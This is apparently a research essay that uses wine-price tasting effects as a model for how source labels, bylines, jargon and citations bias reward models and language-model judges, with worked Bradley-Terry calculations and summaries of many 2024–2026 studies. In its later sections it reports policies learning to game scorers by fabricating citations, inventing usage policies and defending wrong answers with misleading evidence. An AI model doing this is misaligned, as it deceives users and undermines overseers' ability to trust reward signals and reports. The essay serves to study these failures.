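Whether price is really linked to quality also depends on what counts as quality. Rangel's explanation assumes that most people are right to link the two, but untrained drinkers in the blind tastings by Goldstein and colleagues liked expensive wines slightly less. An untrained drinker may therefore be right to use price to predict what a wine guide would say, but wrong to use it to predict how much they will enjoy the bottle.

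A belief can be somewhat wrong and still help. When t and n both equal 1, a taster whose m is wrong by one point has an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the correct m and 1 for taste alone. Relying on taste alone is better only when m is wrong by more than about 1.4 points.

Aigner and Cain doubt that employers could remain wrong about a group's average skill, because competitors who judged better would drive them out of business. Wine drinkers face no such pressure, and Rao suggests that when an expectation makes an experience pleasant, the experience reinforces the expectation. Under the formula, however, the mistake shrinks if the drinker keeps learning. Suppose that wines average 5 at every price, but a drinker believes that expensive ones average 6. With t and n both equal to 1, expensive wines will seem to average 5.5. If the drinker then adopts that as the new belief,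 the next batch will seem to average 5.25. The mistake halves each time, whereas one large blind tasting would remove it at once.

Rangel's explanation leaves out the drawback of this slow correction. Mixing a belief into the pleasure of a sip can make that one judgement more accurate, but it also makes the pleasure a worse test of whether the belief is true.

### True prices and forged ones

A price can also mislead because someone has manipulated it. Mastrobuoni and colleagues cite the economist Michael Spence's condition that a signal is trustworthy only if sellers of bad products would lose money by copying it. Rao explains how a high price can meet this condition. It drives away everyone except buyers who already know the product is good, and the seller recovers the lost sales later, when word spreads. A seller of bad wine can't expect those later sales. This reasoning applies to a winery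 that depends on its reputation, but less well to a restaurant serving tourists who won't return. It doesn't apply to a forger or an experimenter, who can write "$90" on a cheap bottle at no cost.

A forger puts a $90 label on a wine from a price range where quality averages 4. The wine tastes like a 5, and t and n are again 1. A taster who trusts the label expects an average of 6 and estimates 5.5. The best estimate from the true price is 4.5, so the taster's estimate is a full point too high. But the taster hasn't reasoned badly, because without some sign of the forgery, the evidence is the same as for a real $90 wine.

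Someone who knows that forgeries are common should trust the label less. If one in ten $90 labels is forged in this way, the best estimate is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 5.4. If half are forged, it is 5.0, the same as the taste signal. The forgery rate needs no adjustment here because a taste of 5 is equally likely from either kind of wine. A taste of 3 would make forgery more likely, so a careful taster would trust the label even less.

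The tasters in the 2008 scanner experiment rated a $5 wine higher when it was labelled $45. Like people shown a forged label, they had no obvious reason to doubt the price. The experimenters misled them, so the result doesn't show that they would have been wrong to trust real prices. But it does show how easily someone who controls the price could exploit them.

Finding out about a forgery may not undo its effect. If the taster in the example combined a taste of 5 with a price that suggested a 6, they can replace the 6 with a 4 and get 4.5. But if the price changed the experience, they remember a wine that tasted like a 5.5, and combining that with the true average of 4 gives 4.75, which is too high.

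### Counting the price twice and judging the wine alone

The same error can happen with a true price. Suppose a $90 wine seems like a 5.5 because the price affected the tasting. A taster who then reasons that it must be even better because it costs $90 will reach (5.5 + 6) / 2 = 5.75. The taster has counted the price twice, which is a mistake even though price really is linked to quality. People can't easily avoid this if they can't tell how much of their pleasure came from the price.

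Double counting can also involve two people. Suppose a judge at a wine competition sees the price and gives the wine 5.5, the best estimate of its quality from taste and price together. A shopper assumes the score reflects only the taste, adjusts it for the price again and arrives at 5.75. A blind judge would have reported 5, from which the shopper would have reached the correct 5.5. The judge's estimate was more accurate than the blind score, but less useful to someone who already knew the price.

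A competition has another reason to hide prices, because its task is to compare the wines themselves. Aigner and Cain show that an employer can estimate two equally able workers differently if their groups have different averages, even when the employer is right about both groups. The same can happen if two wines have a true quality of 5 but come from price ranges with average qualities of 4 and 6. A judge using the formula with t and n both equal to 1 will on average give them 4.5 and 5.5. The estimates are correct on average across all the wines at each price, but a good cheap wine will on average score lower than an equally good expensive one. That is an error in a contest meant to find the best wine, even though every price is true.

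A dinner guest has a different task. If hearing that the wine cost $90 makes the guest enjoy it more, the guest is right to expect more pleasure from it. The guest would be wrong to expect the same pleasure from the same wine if no one had mentioned the price.

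## How a source label can gain weight in a reward model

A wine taster is either blind or not. With a reward model, a source label can get in at two points. The raters whose preference judgements train the model may see who wrote each answer, for example on the website where they compare answers. The model itself sees the label only if the developer's software includes it in the text that the model scores. Either can happen without the other, which gives four cases:

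| | Model sees the label | Model doesn't see the label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters see the label | The model can copy the raters' bias | The bias can enter through wording that goes with the label |
| Raters don't see the label | The model can use the label to make up for poor reading of the text | Only wording that goes with the source can matter |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a preference judgement teaches the model about a label directly only when the two answers have different labels.

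### When raters and the model both see the label

Suppose raters compare answers of equal quality and pick the one with the cardiologist's byline 62% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often raters pick each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 62% corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49, so a well-fitted model will score the answer with the byline about half a point higher.

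Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested how a known bias passes through a reward model, using gender instead of authorship. A language model had to recommend either a mostly female or a mostly male occupation to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. The researchers took preference judgements that went against the stereotype and reversed each with a set probability. They trained reward models on the altered judgements, used these models to select responses, and fine-tuned a policy on those responses.

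The more judgements the researchers reversed, the more often the policy's recommendations followed the stereotype. The same thing happened when they asked it to recommend films, although they had introduced the bias only in judgements about jobs. A bias towards cardiologists' bylines might spread from medical answers to other subjects in the same way. But this result is only indirect evidence about source labels, because the names in the experiment identified the person the answer was for, not the person who wrote it.

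### When only the model sees the label

Hiding bylines from raters keeps prejudice about them out of the preference judgements, but the reward model can still learn to use them. If answers with a particular byline are better on average, the byline helps predict which answer the raters chose, and training reinforces anything that improves that prediction.

In this example with invented numbers, answers with a cardiologist's byline have an average quality of 1, and answers without one have an average of 0. Within each group, quality has a variance of 1. The raters judge quality accurately from the text, but the reward model's estimates have errors, also with a variance of 1. Because the model gives the same text the same score every time, it consistently overrates some texts and underrates others.

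The model is in the same position as the taster who combines a noisy taste with an informative price, so the same formula applies. The best estimate is halfway between the model's reading of the text and the average for the group. A text that seems to be worth 1 gets (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 with the byline and (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 without it. The identical texts end up 0.5 apart, although the raters were unbiased and never saw a byline. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into a predicted preference of 62% for the labelled copy.

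The figure is approximate because the formula gives the estimate of quality with the smallest squared error, while a reward model learns to predict choices. Even the best estimate leaves the true quality of two answers uncertain, and averaging the predicted probability over that uncertainty moves it towards 50%. With these numbers, it comes to about 60%, or a score gap of 0.41. Real qualities and errors also won't follow exact bell curves, and training may not find the best fit.

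The label gets less weight when the model estimates quality more accurately. If the errors have a variance of 0.25, the gap falls to 0.2 and the predicted preference to 55%. If the variance is 3, the gap rises to 0.75 and the predicted preference to 68%. The label would not improve the predictions of a model that judged quality as well as the raters did, because the raters' choices depended only on the text.

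Current reward models don't read nearly that well. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 967 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers drafted the sound answers, and a language model then rewrote each one with a single flaw, keeping its length and structure. The reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of all pairs, and in 55% to 90% of the pairs where the flaw was fake or unsupported authority. On one type of fake authority, the smallest model scored the sound answer higher in only 34% of pairs.

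Model size didn't predict these results well. A model with 1.8 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in 90% of the fake-authority pairs, and one with 8 billion did so in 72%. The experiment shows that reward models misread answers, but it doesn't measure the effect of a label, because the two answers in each pair differed in substance.

Language-model judges have similar trouble when they have no correct answer to compare with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that they then score how plausible an answer is, not whether it is correct. A policy trained against such judges learned to produce wrong answers that they accepted. A panel of judges from three model families, with a strict rule for acceptance, still accepted 55% of these answers.

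Poor reading also adds to any bias the raters have, so a reward model can be more biased than the people whose judgements trained it. Suppose the raters in the example could see the bylines and added 0.5 to every answer with a cardiologist's name. The model would learn that bonus as well as the 0.5 that makes up for its own errors. It would score an answer with the name about 1 point above an identical answer without it, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, although the raters themselves would choose the labelled copy only 62% of the time.

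### When the model doesn't see the label

If the byline never enters the model's input, changing it can't change the score, but the raters' bias can still get in through the wording. Suppose raters add 0.5 for a cardiologist's byline, even though cardiologists' answers are no better. Cardiologists wrote 80% of the answers that contain the word "contraindicated" and 20% of the rest, so the raters added an average of 0.4 to answers with the word and 0.1 to answers without it. The model can lower its loss by scoring answers with the word about 0.3 higher. A student who writes "contraindicated" then gets this increase, while a cardiologist who uses plain words does not.

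Limiting what a reward model can learn from the wording can reduce this problem. Gaebler and colleagues also built reward models that added up scores for 89 separate behaviours and used no other information about the response. One score recorded whether a response treated people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited. With these reward models, the policy's recommendations changed little as the researchers reversed more judgements. The researchers note that the bias could still enter if some of the other scores correlated with stereotyped recommendations.

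Raters who don't see the byline either may still guess the author from the style. Even raters who never think about the author can teach a model to favour expert-sounding prose. If cardiologists' answers really are better, their vocabulary helps to predict quality that the model misreads, as the byline did. With the invented figures for quality, reading errors and the use of "contraindicated", the word would be worth about 0.3, much the same as with the biased raters. So you can't tell from the word's score alone whether it came from prejudice or from a real difference in quality.

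Citations are another feature of a text that correlates with its source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a scorer that used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and journal names looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. The scorer compared answers from a base model, with pretraining only, with answers from the finished version of the same model. It favoured the finished model in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because of the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties.

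Naboulsi trained the scorer on answers from another family of models, and half of those answers came from versions with further training. The 86% is therefore weaker evidence that human raters reward citations than that further training makes models cite more.

### What the model brings from pretraining

A reward model starts from a language model whose training text included many mentions of cardiologists, students, Stanford and chatbots, along with people's opinions of them. Those opinions could affect how the reward model scores a labelled answer, even if none of the preference judgements it was trained on involved a label.

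The reward head is typically a single linear layer, according to Yang and colleagues, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list h. For a byline, this gives:

label effect = w · (h with the byline − h without it)

Here w is the list of weights in the reward head, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. Pretraining strongly affects how the byline changes h, and preference training sets w. If the byline changes h in some of the same ways as careful reasoning does, a reward head that learns to score careful reasoning higher will also score answers with the byline higher, even though no training pair contained a byline.

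No experiment has yet tested whether a byline gains weight in a reward model this way, but there is good evidence that other associations survive preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. One reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer had built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

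Across ten reward models, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. These results concern values rather than trust in sources, so they show that a reward model can inherit preferences from its base model, but not how much weight a source label gains this way.

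A language model can also learn from its training text which sources are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. One training statement might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and separate training questions might ask what xyz did. Each statement began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and statements with the second never did.

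The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions. Afterward, its answers relied more on those with the reliable tag. The tag had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned to treat it as a sign of reliability.

In another version, the tags were right only some of the time. The model ignored them when they were right half the time, but when they were right 95% of the time, false statements with the reliable tag influenced the model more than true statements with the unreliable one. This is close to the case where only the reward model sees the label, because a label that is usually accurate can gain enough weight to mislead the model when it is wrong.

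The data were artificial, and the effects were small. But the effects were noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters and were stronger in larger ones, so they may matter more in today's much larger models. The researchers also can't explain one result that doesn't fit the others. When asked directly who a made-up name stood for, models did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

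Some developers have put source labels into pretraining on purpose. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web address to the start of its text. The model learned more efficiently, and after training, adding a suitable address to a prompt steered its behaviour. Experiments with scrambled addresses indicated that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the words in the address.

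*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that adding metadata during pre-training made a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. If the same happens with natural text, a reward model built on such a language model might read short answers less well and therefore depend more on the label.

Pretraining and preference judgements can both contribute to the same label effect. *The human-authorship halo* suggests that AI models absorbed a bias against AI authorship during training, partly from preference judgements, but it tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of the two stages.

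### Labels that the policy can write

A reward model that scores answers higher for carrying a label does more harm if the policy can add the label itself. A policy can write "according to a Stanford study" whether or not the study exists, but it can't change a metadata field that only the developer's software fills in.

Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that training aims at when there is a penalty for drifting from the original:

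new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original policy mentions a Stanford study in 1% of its answers, the mention adds 0.5 to the score and changes nothing else, and β is 10. The odds of a mention then rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, from 1:99 to about 3:2, so 60% of answers will mention a Stanford study. With a much stronger penalty, at β = 1, the share rises only to 1.6%.

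The half point for mentioning a study may have been justified at first, if the answers that cited studies in the training data were better. But the reward model's weights usually stay fixed while the policy trains. Once the policy adds the phrase to good and bad answers alike, the phrase no longer indicates quality, yet it still raises the score by half a point.

Training can reinforce only what the policy actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which flaw in a language-model judge a policy would exploit first. They calculated each pattern's exposure:

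exposure = N × p × f

A pattern's exposure depends on the number of responses in a training step (N), the share of responses in which the policy produces the pattern (p), and the chance that the judge wrongly accepts it (f). Policies learned to exploit their judges in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to increase rapidly in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most readily was first in only 6. If the policy can't write a metadata field, p is zero for that field, so its exposure is zero however much the judge favours the label.

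The patterns in these runs were junk answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", and were so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the policy's earlier training. Source claims don't need to be added this way, because models already make them. In Naboulsi's experiment, Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.89 citations per answer on questions designed to elicit them, before any training on preference judgements.

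The next stage of Tülu 3's training used preference judgements to adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Citations rose to 1.37 per answer. They rose by about half in the version with 70 billion parameters, and by three quarters in another open model, OLMo 2. But an earlier stage, in which the models imitated example answers, had increased citations more. The study never changed the reward, and the models may have become better at following instructions, so Naboulsi doesn't claim that rewards caused the rise.

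When Naboulsi asked for citations, an estimated 74% of answers from models with this further training contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 34% when the prompt didn't ask for them. These figures may be too high, because about a fifth of the automatic fabrication verdicts checked by hand were wrong.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did control the reward in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written scorer that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Citations rose elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer, while answers became less than twice as long, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. Every case name the researchers extracted from a test set after training passed an automatic check for plausible form, but the check couldn't show whether the cases existed.

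The share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the answers grew until they reached the length limit, which often left no room for the final "yes" or "no". The fall is therefore weak evidence of harm from the citations themselves. The experiment also can't show that reward models trained on preference judgements reward citations, because this scorer was designed to do so. It does show how readily a policy adds citations when they are rewarded.

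Training against learned scorers has produced similar behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after training on human feedback, models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models trained against language-model judges learned to cite made-up usage policies, which helped them get high scores from other judges too. These are appeals to authority within the answer, not claims about who wrote it, but a model can write either just as easily.

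Such appeals don't work on every scorer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes attempts to sway GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, by inserting references into answers. In one, the researchers spread five to seven closely matched references through each answer in a formal academic style. Neither this nor a simpler version worked. Training against that judge would not have rewarded a policy for adding references of this kind.

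Keeping a label in a protected metadata field stops the policy from forging it, but the policy may still be able to imitate the wording that goes with it. If raters saw bylines and favoured cardiologists' answers, a reward model trained on those ratings without the bylines may have learned to give higher scores to words cardiologists tend to use, such as "contraindicated". The policy can then raise its score by using those words more often.

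## Evidence that source labels move language-model judges and reward models

Researchers have tested the effect of source labels on language-model judges far more than on trained reward models, probably because they can test a judge by changing one line of its prompt. One experiment on judges closely followed the design of the wine experiments, with blind, open and reversed labels, and gave people and models the same task.

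### Queneau and GPT-4

*The human-authorship halo*, by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, uses a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one dull story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each, given only a plain telling of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 language models saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style.

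In the blind condition, the passages were called A and B. In the open condition, they had the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The reversed condition swapped these labels. Each person saw only one condition, so nobody could notice that a passage's stated author had changed.

The table shows how often evaluators chose the AI-written version. Its last row comes from a second experiment, in which 14 models both wrote and judged the passages.

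| Evaluators | Open | Blind | Reversed | Shift from open to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 39.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The shift reflects two changes, because swapping the labels gives the AI-written passage the human label and takes that label away from Queneau's. The Bradley-Terry formula can convert the shift into the advantage of one label over the other. For the 13 models, the swap multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's version by 4.21. Half the natural logarithm of 4.21 is 0.72, which is the human label's lead over the AI label, in log-odds, when the text is the same. The formula then predicts that the models would choose the human-labelled text 67% of the time. For people, the odds rose by a factor of 1.75, which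 gives a lead of 0.28 and a preference of 57%. These conversions are rough, since they average over passages and judges that differ a great deal. They also can't show whether judges favour human authors or penalise AI, because every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label.

All 13 models shifted towards the human label, each by more than people did on average. Llama 4 Maverick shifted the least and GPT-3.5 Turbo by far the most. Some models may have recognised Queneau's text, which would have given them evidence that the reversed labels were wrong.

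The original labels also differed in prestige, since one named a celebrated author and the other a commercial product. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the model part of the experiment with two new pairs of labels. One pair gave the AI more prestige ("written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human"), and the other was neutral ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"). Both pairs produced a bias towards the human label that Haverals and Martin describe as comparable in size to the original. They found the same pattern with the neutral pair after removing the randomness from the models' output.

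The bias in models therefore doesn't depend on Queneau's name or on the contrast between "written" and "generated". But people saw only the original labels, so the finding that models are 2.5 times as susceptible as people is based only on that wording.

The second experiment tested whether the effect depended on something specific to GPT-4's prose. Each of the 14 models wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged the results under all three conditions, giving 17,596 valid choices. The shift averaged 25.8 points but ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 across the 196 combinations of judge and writer. Each combination includes only 30 exercises, so part of that spread must be due to chance.

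The judges also had to explain their choices. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages, once with the true labels and once with the labels reversed. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these pairs. Some choices would change on a second run even if the labels stayed the same, but these random changes would go in both directions equally. A net shift of 25.8 points implies that about nine in ten of the changes favoured the passage with the human label.

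The models' reasons changed along with their choices. When a model discussed how well the passages followed a formal rule under both sets of labels, it reversed its argument 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. One exercise, the lipogram, bans the letter "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times, but the models chose it in 64% of runs when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 29% under its true label, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for avoiding the letter throughout. People chose it less often under Queneau's name, 18% of the time compared with 39% under its true label, although with about 30 people in each group that difference could be chance.

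The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how a model defends its choice but may not show how it made that choice. Even so, they suggest that developers who read a judge's reasoning to check for bias could miss it, because a judge influenced by a byline may give only reasons that concern the text.

### A much smaller effect on ratings

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Rushitha Satla and Nithin Nagaraj found that models rated an answer only slightly higher when the prompt attributed it to them than when it attributed it to another assistant. They asked models to rate the reliability of identical answers from 1 to 7. Across 40 versions of various models, the average difference was 0.105 points, with a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.157. The effect is probably real, but it is less than 2% of the scale's range. Compared with no stated author, the model's own name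 added about 0.06 points and the other assistant's name took away about 0.05.

Satla and Nagaraj also showed models a wrong answer under each label and asked for a final answer. All 34 versions in this comparison corrected every wrong answer, whoever had supposedly written it. These errors were easy to correct, so the result can't show whether a label would make models less likely to correct harder ones.

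Several differences between the tasks could explain why choices shifted by 34 points in one experiment while ratings barely moved in the other. Haverals and Martin compared a human author with an AI, and people have written many opinions about how the two differ. Satla and Nagaraj compared two AI systems, and a model has less basis for treating one of them as more reliable.

Literary style also has no correct answer. A label, like a price, should affect a judgment more when the judge's own reading is noisy, and should add little when a model can correct every wrong answer by itself. The lipogram fits this explanation even though its rule is objective, because language models are poor at tasks involving single letters and so their own reading of the passage was noisy.

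The form of the response also matters. Without labels, the 13 models chose between Queneau and GPT-4 almost evenly, so a small change in how they judged the passages could reverse many choices. Suppose a judge would score two passages 5.0 and 5.1. A label that adds 0.2 to the first reverses the choice, but would barely change a rating from 1 to 7. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

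### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under each other's names

In a smaller experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write one short blog post each for ten titles. The same three models then judged all the posts with no names, with the true names, and with two arrangements of false names. Under each labeling, they chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

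The names had a large effect on the choices. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with the true names, and only 18% when those posts were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names and 11% with the true names. It chose ChatGPT's posts 61% of the time when they were labeled as Claude's.

Choices moved by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings on a 100-point scale moved by at most 12 points. This supports the idea that a forced choice magnifies a modest change in judgement. Ratings of informativeness moved most, while ratings of conciseness, which a reader can check at a glance, stayed fairly stable.

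Gemini's harsher scoring of its own posts also affects how to interpret Satla and Nagaraj's result. If some models give higher scores to text labelled with their own name and others give lower scores, the average effect over 40 versions will be small even where the effects on individual models are large.

The directions of the effects in this experiment are more trustworthy than their sizes. Saraf and colleagues used only 30 posts and three judges, and they report no confidence intervals. Each false arrangement changed all three names at once, so a post under Gemini's name always competed with one under Claude's. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a penalty for one name from a bonus for the other.

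### Endorsers and citations

Two larger experiments attached a source to a claim, varied how impressive the source was, and checked whether models still answered correctly. They didn't measure how a judge scores an answer.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's rank varied.

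An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. When the line recommended a wrong answer, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Who recommended the wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points |

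The model also became more confident in its answers when a physician misled it. When the physician was right, its accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

Responding more strongly to higher rank isn't a mistake in itself, since a model that is right about half the time has good reason to defer to a physician. The physicians in the experiment were wrong half the time, but the model saw each question separately, so, like a taster who trusts a forged price, it had no way to learn that the label was unreliable.

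Other models follow the pattern less consistently. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B did better with a high-school student's wrong recommendation than with none. Mammen and colleagues took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, without letting it reason first, and no model scored above 37% on these questions unaided. Any change to the prompt can apparently shift the answers of a model that is close to guessing.

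Mammen and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on unlabelled answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student. Subtracting the difference between the two from the models' activity made the models less susceptible to misleading recommendations from named experts. Expert-sounding prose and an expert's title therefore seem to affect some of the same numbers inside a language model. This overlap could give source labels weight even if no training pairs included them.

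*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and made-up citations. Adding a citation raised the average error rate across true and false claims for all seven models tested. The increase was largest when a true claim had a made-up citation, at 3 to 22 percentage points.

The models made more errors about true claims when a citation supported them, and even real citations had this effect in six of the seven models. If the models simply trusted citations, they should have made fewer of these errors. On false claims, made-up citations reduced errors by 7 to 14 points in three models and increased them slightly in three others. Some models may treat a citation as a reason for suspicion, which would help them with false claims and hurt them with true ones.

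Khurana and colleagues drew the cited venues from four tiers, ranging from obscure to elite, and used surnames from different parts of the world. Venue tier and surname origin each had at most a negligible effect on the error rates.

This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of an endorser's rank. The difference may arise because "board-certified physician" makes the rank explicit, while a journal's name can only have an effect if the model has learned the journal's reputation. It could also arise because an endorser recommends one of the available options, which a model can copy when it is uncertain. Nobody has tested either explanation. For now, an effect from one kind of authority is weak evidence that another kind has an effect.

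### Length, formatting and flattery in trained reward models

Research on trained reward models has focused on surface features, where the evidence is strong. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected a right and a wrong answer to each of about 1,300 prompts and rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. They checked how often nearly 40 reward models gave the right answer the higher score.

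Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B performed best on average. It picked the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, and 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly below chance.

An example about Schrödinger's cat shows how this happens. One reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer answer with the same mistake scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that 54% of raters would prefer the long wrong answer to the short correct one.

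Newer and larger models still have the problem. Shinoda and colleagues tested a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 92.8% on the easiest comparisons and 52.4% on the hardest. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reward models averaged 52.5% on the hardest comparisons before any correction, and the best scored 60.0%.

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers more features. For features such as length and citations, they had a language model rewrite pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained the feature and the better answer lost it. A second, stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. They then counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong. For gender and race, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer, so a changed choice means the statement made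 the better answer lose.

The table gives the range of results for seven trained reward models and for seven general language models acting as judges.

| Feature | Correct choices that became wrong, reward models | Correct choices that became wrong, general-purpose judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5–38.2% | 11.2–66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4–50.2% | 12.2–42.2% |
| Agreement with the user | 10.5–20.5% | 8.1–39.7% |
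| Citations | 3.5–12.4% | 3.1–28.2% |
| Stated gender | 15.2–35.2% | 8.9–22.0% |
| Stated race | 18.0–55.0% | 12.7–29.5% |

The two most robust reward models came from one series, trained on a large and carefully filtered set of preference judgements. High accuracy did not guarantee robustness. Another reward model matched the better of those two on unaltered answers, at about 83%, but lost twice as many correct choices once the features were added.

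Reward models that respond to a surface feature are sometimes matching what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of four trained reward models with human choices on 100 counterfactual pairs per feature. Both the reward models and people strongly preferred answers laid out as lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models' preferences on flattery were also close to people's, but language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

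The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Jargon is relevant to source labels because expert-sounding vocabulary can suggest an expert source, as a byline does. In the data used to train these models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned a much more general rule from this slight tendency, although a correlation in the training data doesn't prove that it did.

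### Direct tests of authorship on reward models

Few experiments have tested whether a statement about the author affects a trained reward model's judgment. JudgeBiasBench includes a similar test using made-up citations, and its results are fairly reassuring. In each of the seven reward models, the citations turned fewer correct choices into wrong ones than length, formatting or agreement with the user did. Any rewriting of an answer can change a close decision, regardless of the feature added, so a rate of 3.5% may be little more than noise.

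Language-model judges vary so widely in their response to citations that results for one judge are weak evidence about another. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that references to books and quotations strongly influenced most of the judges it tested. In JudgeBiasBench, citations turned 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct choices into incorrect ones, compared with 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.5% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to write evaluations.

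The statements about gender and race are closer to a byline, since they describe the person who supposedly wrote the answer. Adding them turned between 15% and 55% of the reward models' correct choices into wrong ones. But "I am a woman" is irrelevant to an answer about decimals, and a reward model might give a lower score to any answer with an irrelevant opening. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the loss is due to gender.

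Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on public preference data and compared answers that were identical except for their opening sentence. They trained one of these, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, using readers' votes as the preference judgements. It scored an answer higher with "I am a woman" at the start than without it in 98.8% of cases. Adding "I am a man" raised the score in 93% of cases, and "I am a woman" scored higher than "I am a man" in 90%.

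Those percentages measure how consistent the effect was, but not how large. A sentence that raised every answer's score by a hundredth of a point would win every comparison. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the shifts in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

Kumar and colleagues give a better estimate of the effect's size because they added the statement to only one of two different answers. The model normally agreed with the forum's readers 79% of the time. Putting "I am a woman" in front of the less popular answer lowered agreement by 18 percentage points, and putting it in front of the more popular one raised agreement by 9. The statement therefore outweighed real differences between answers in many cases.

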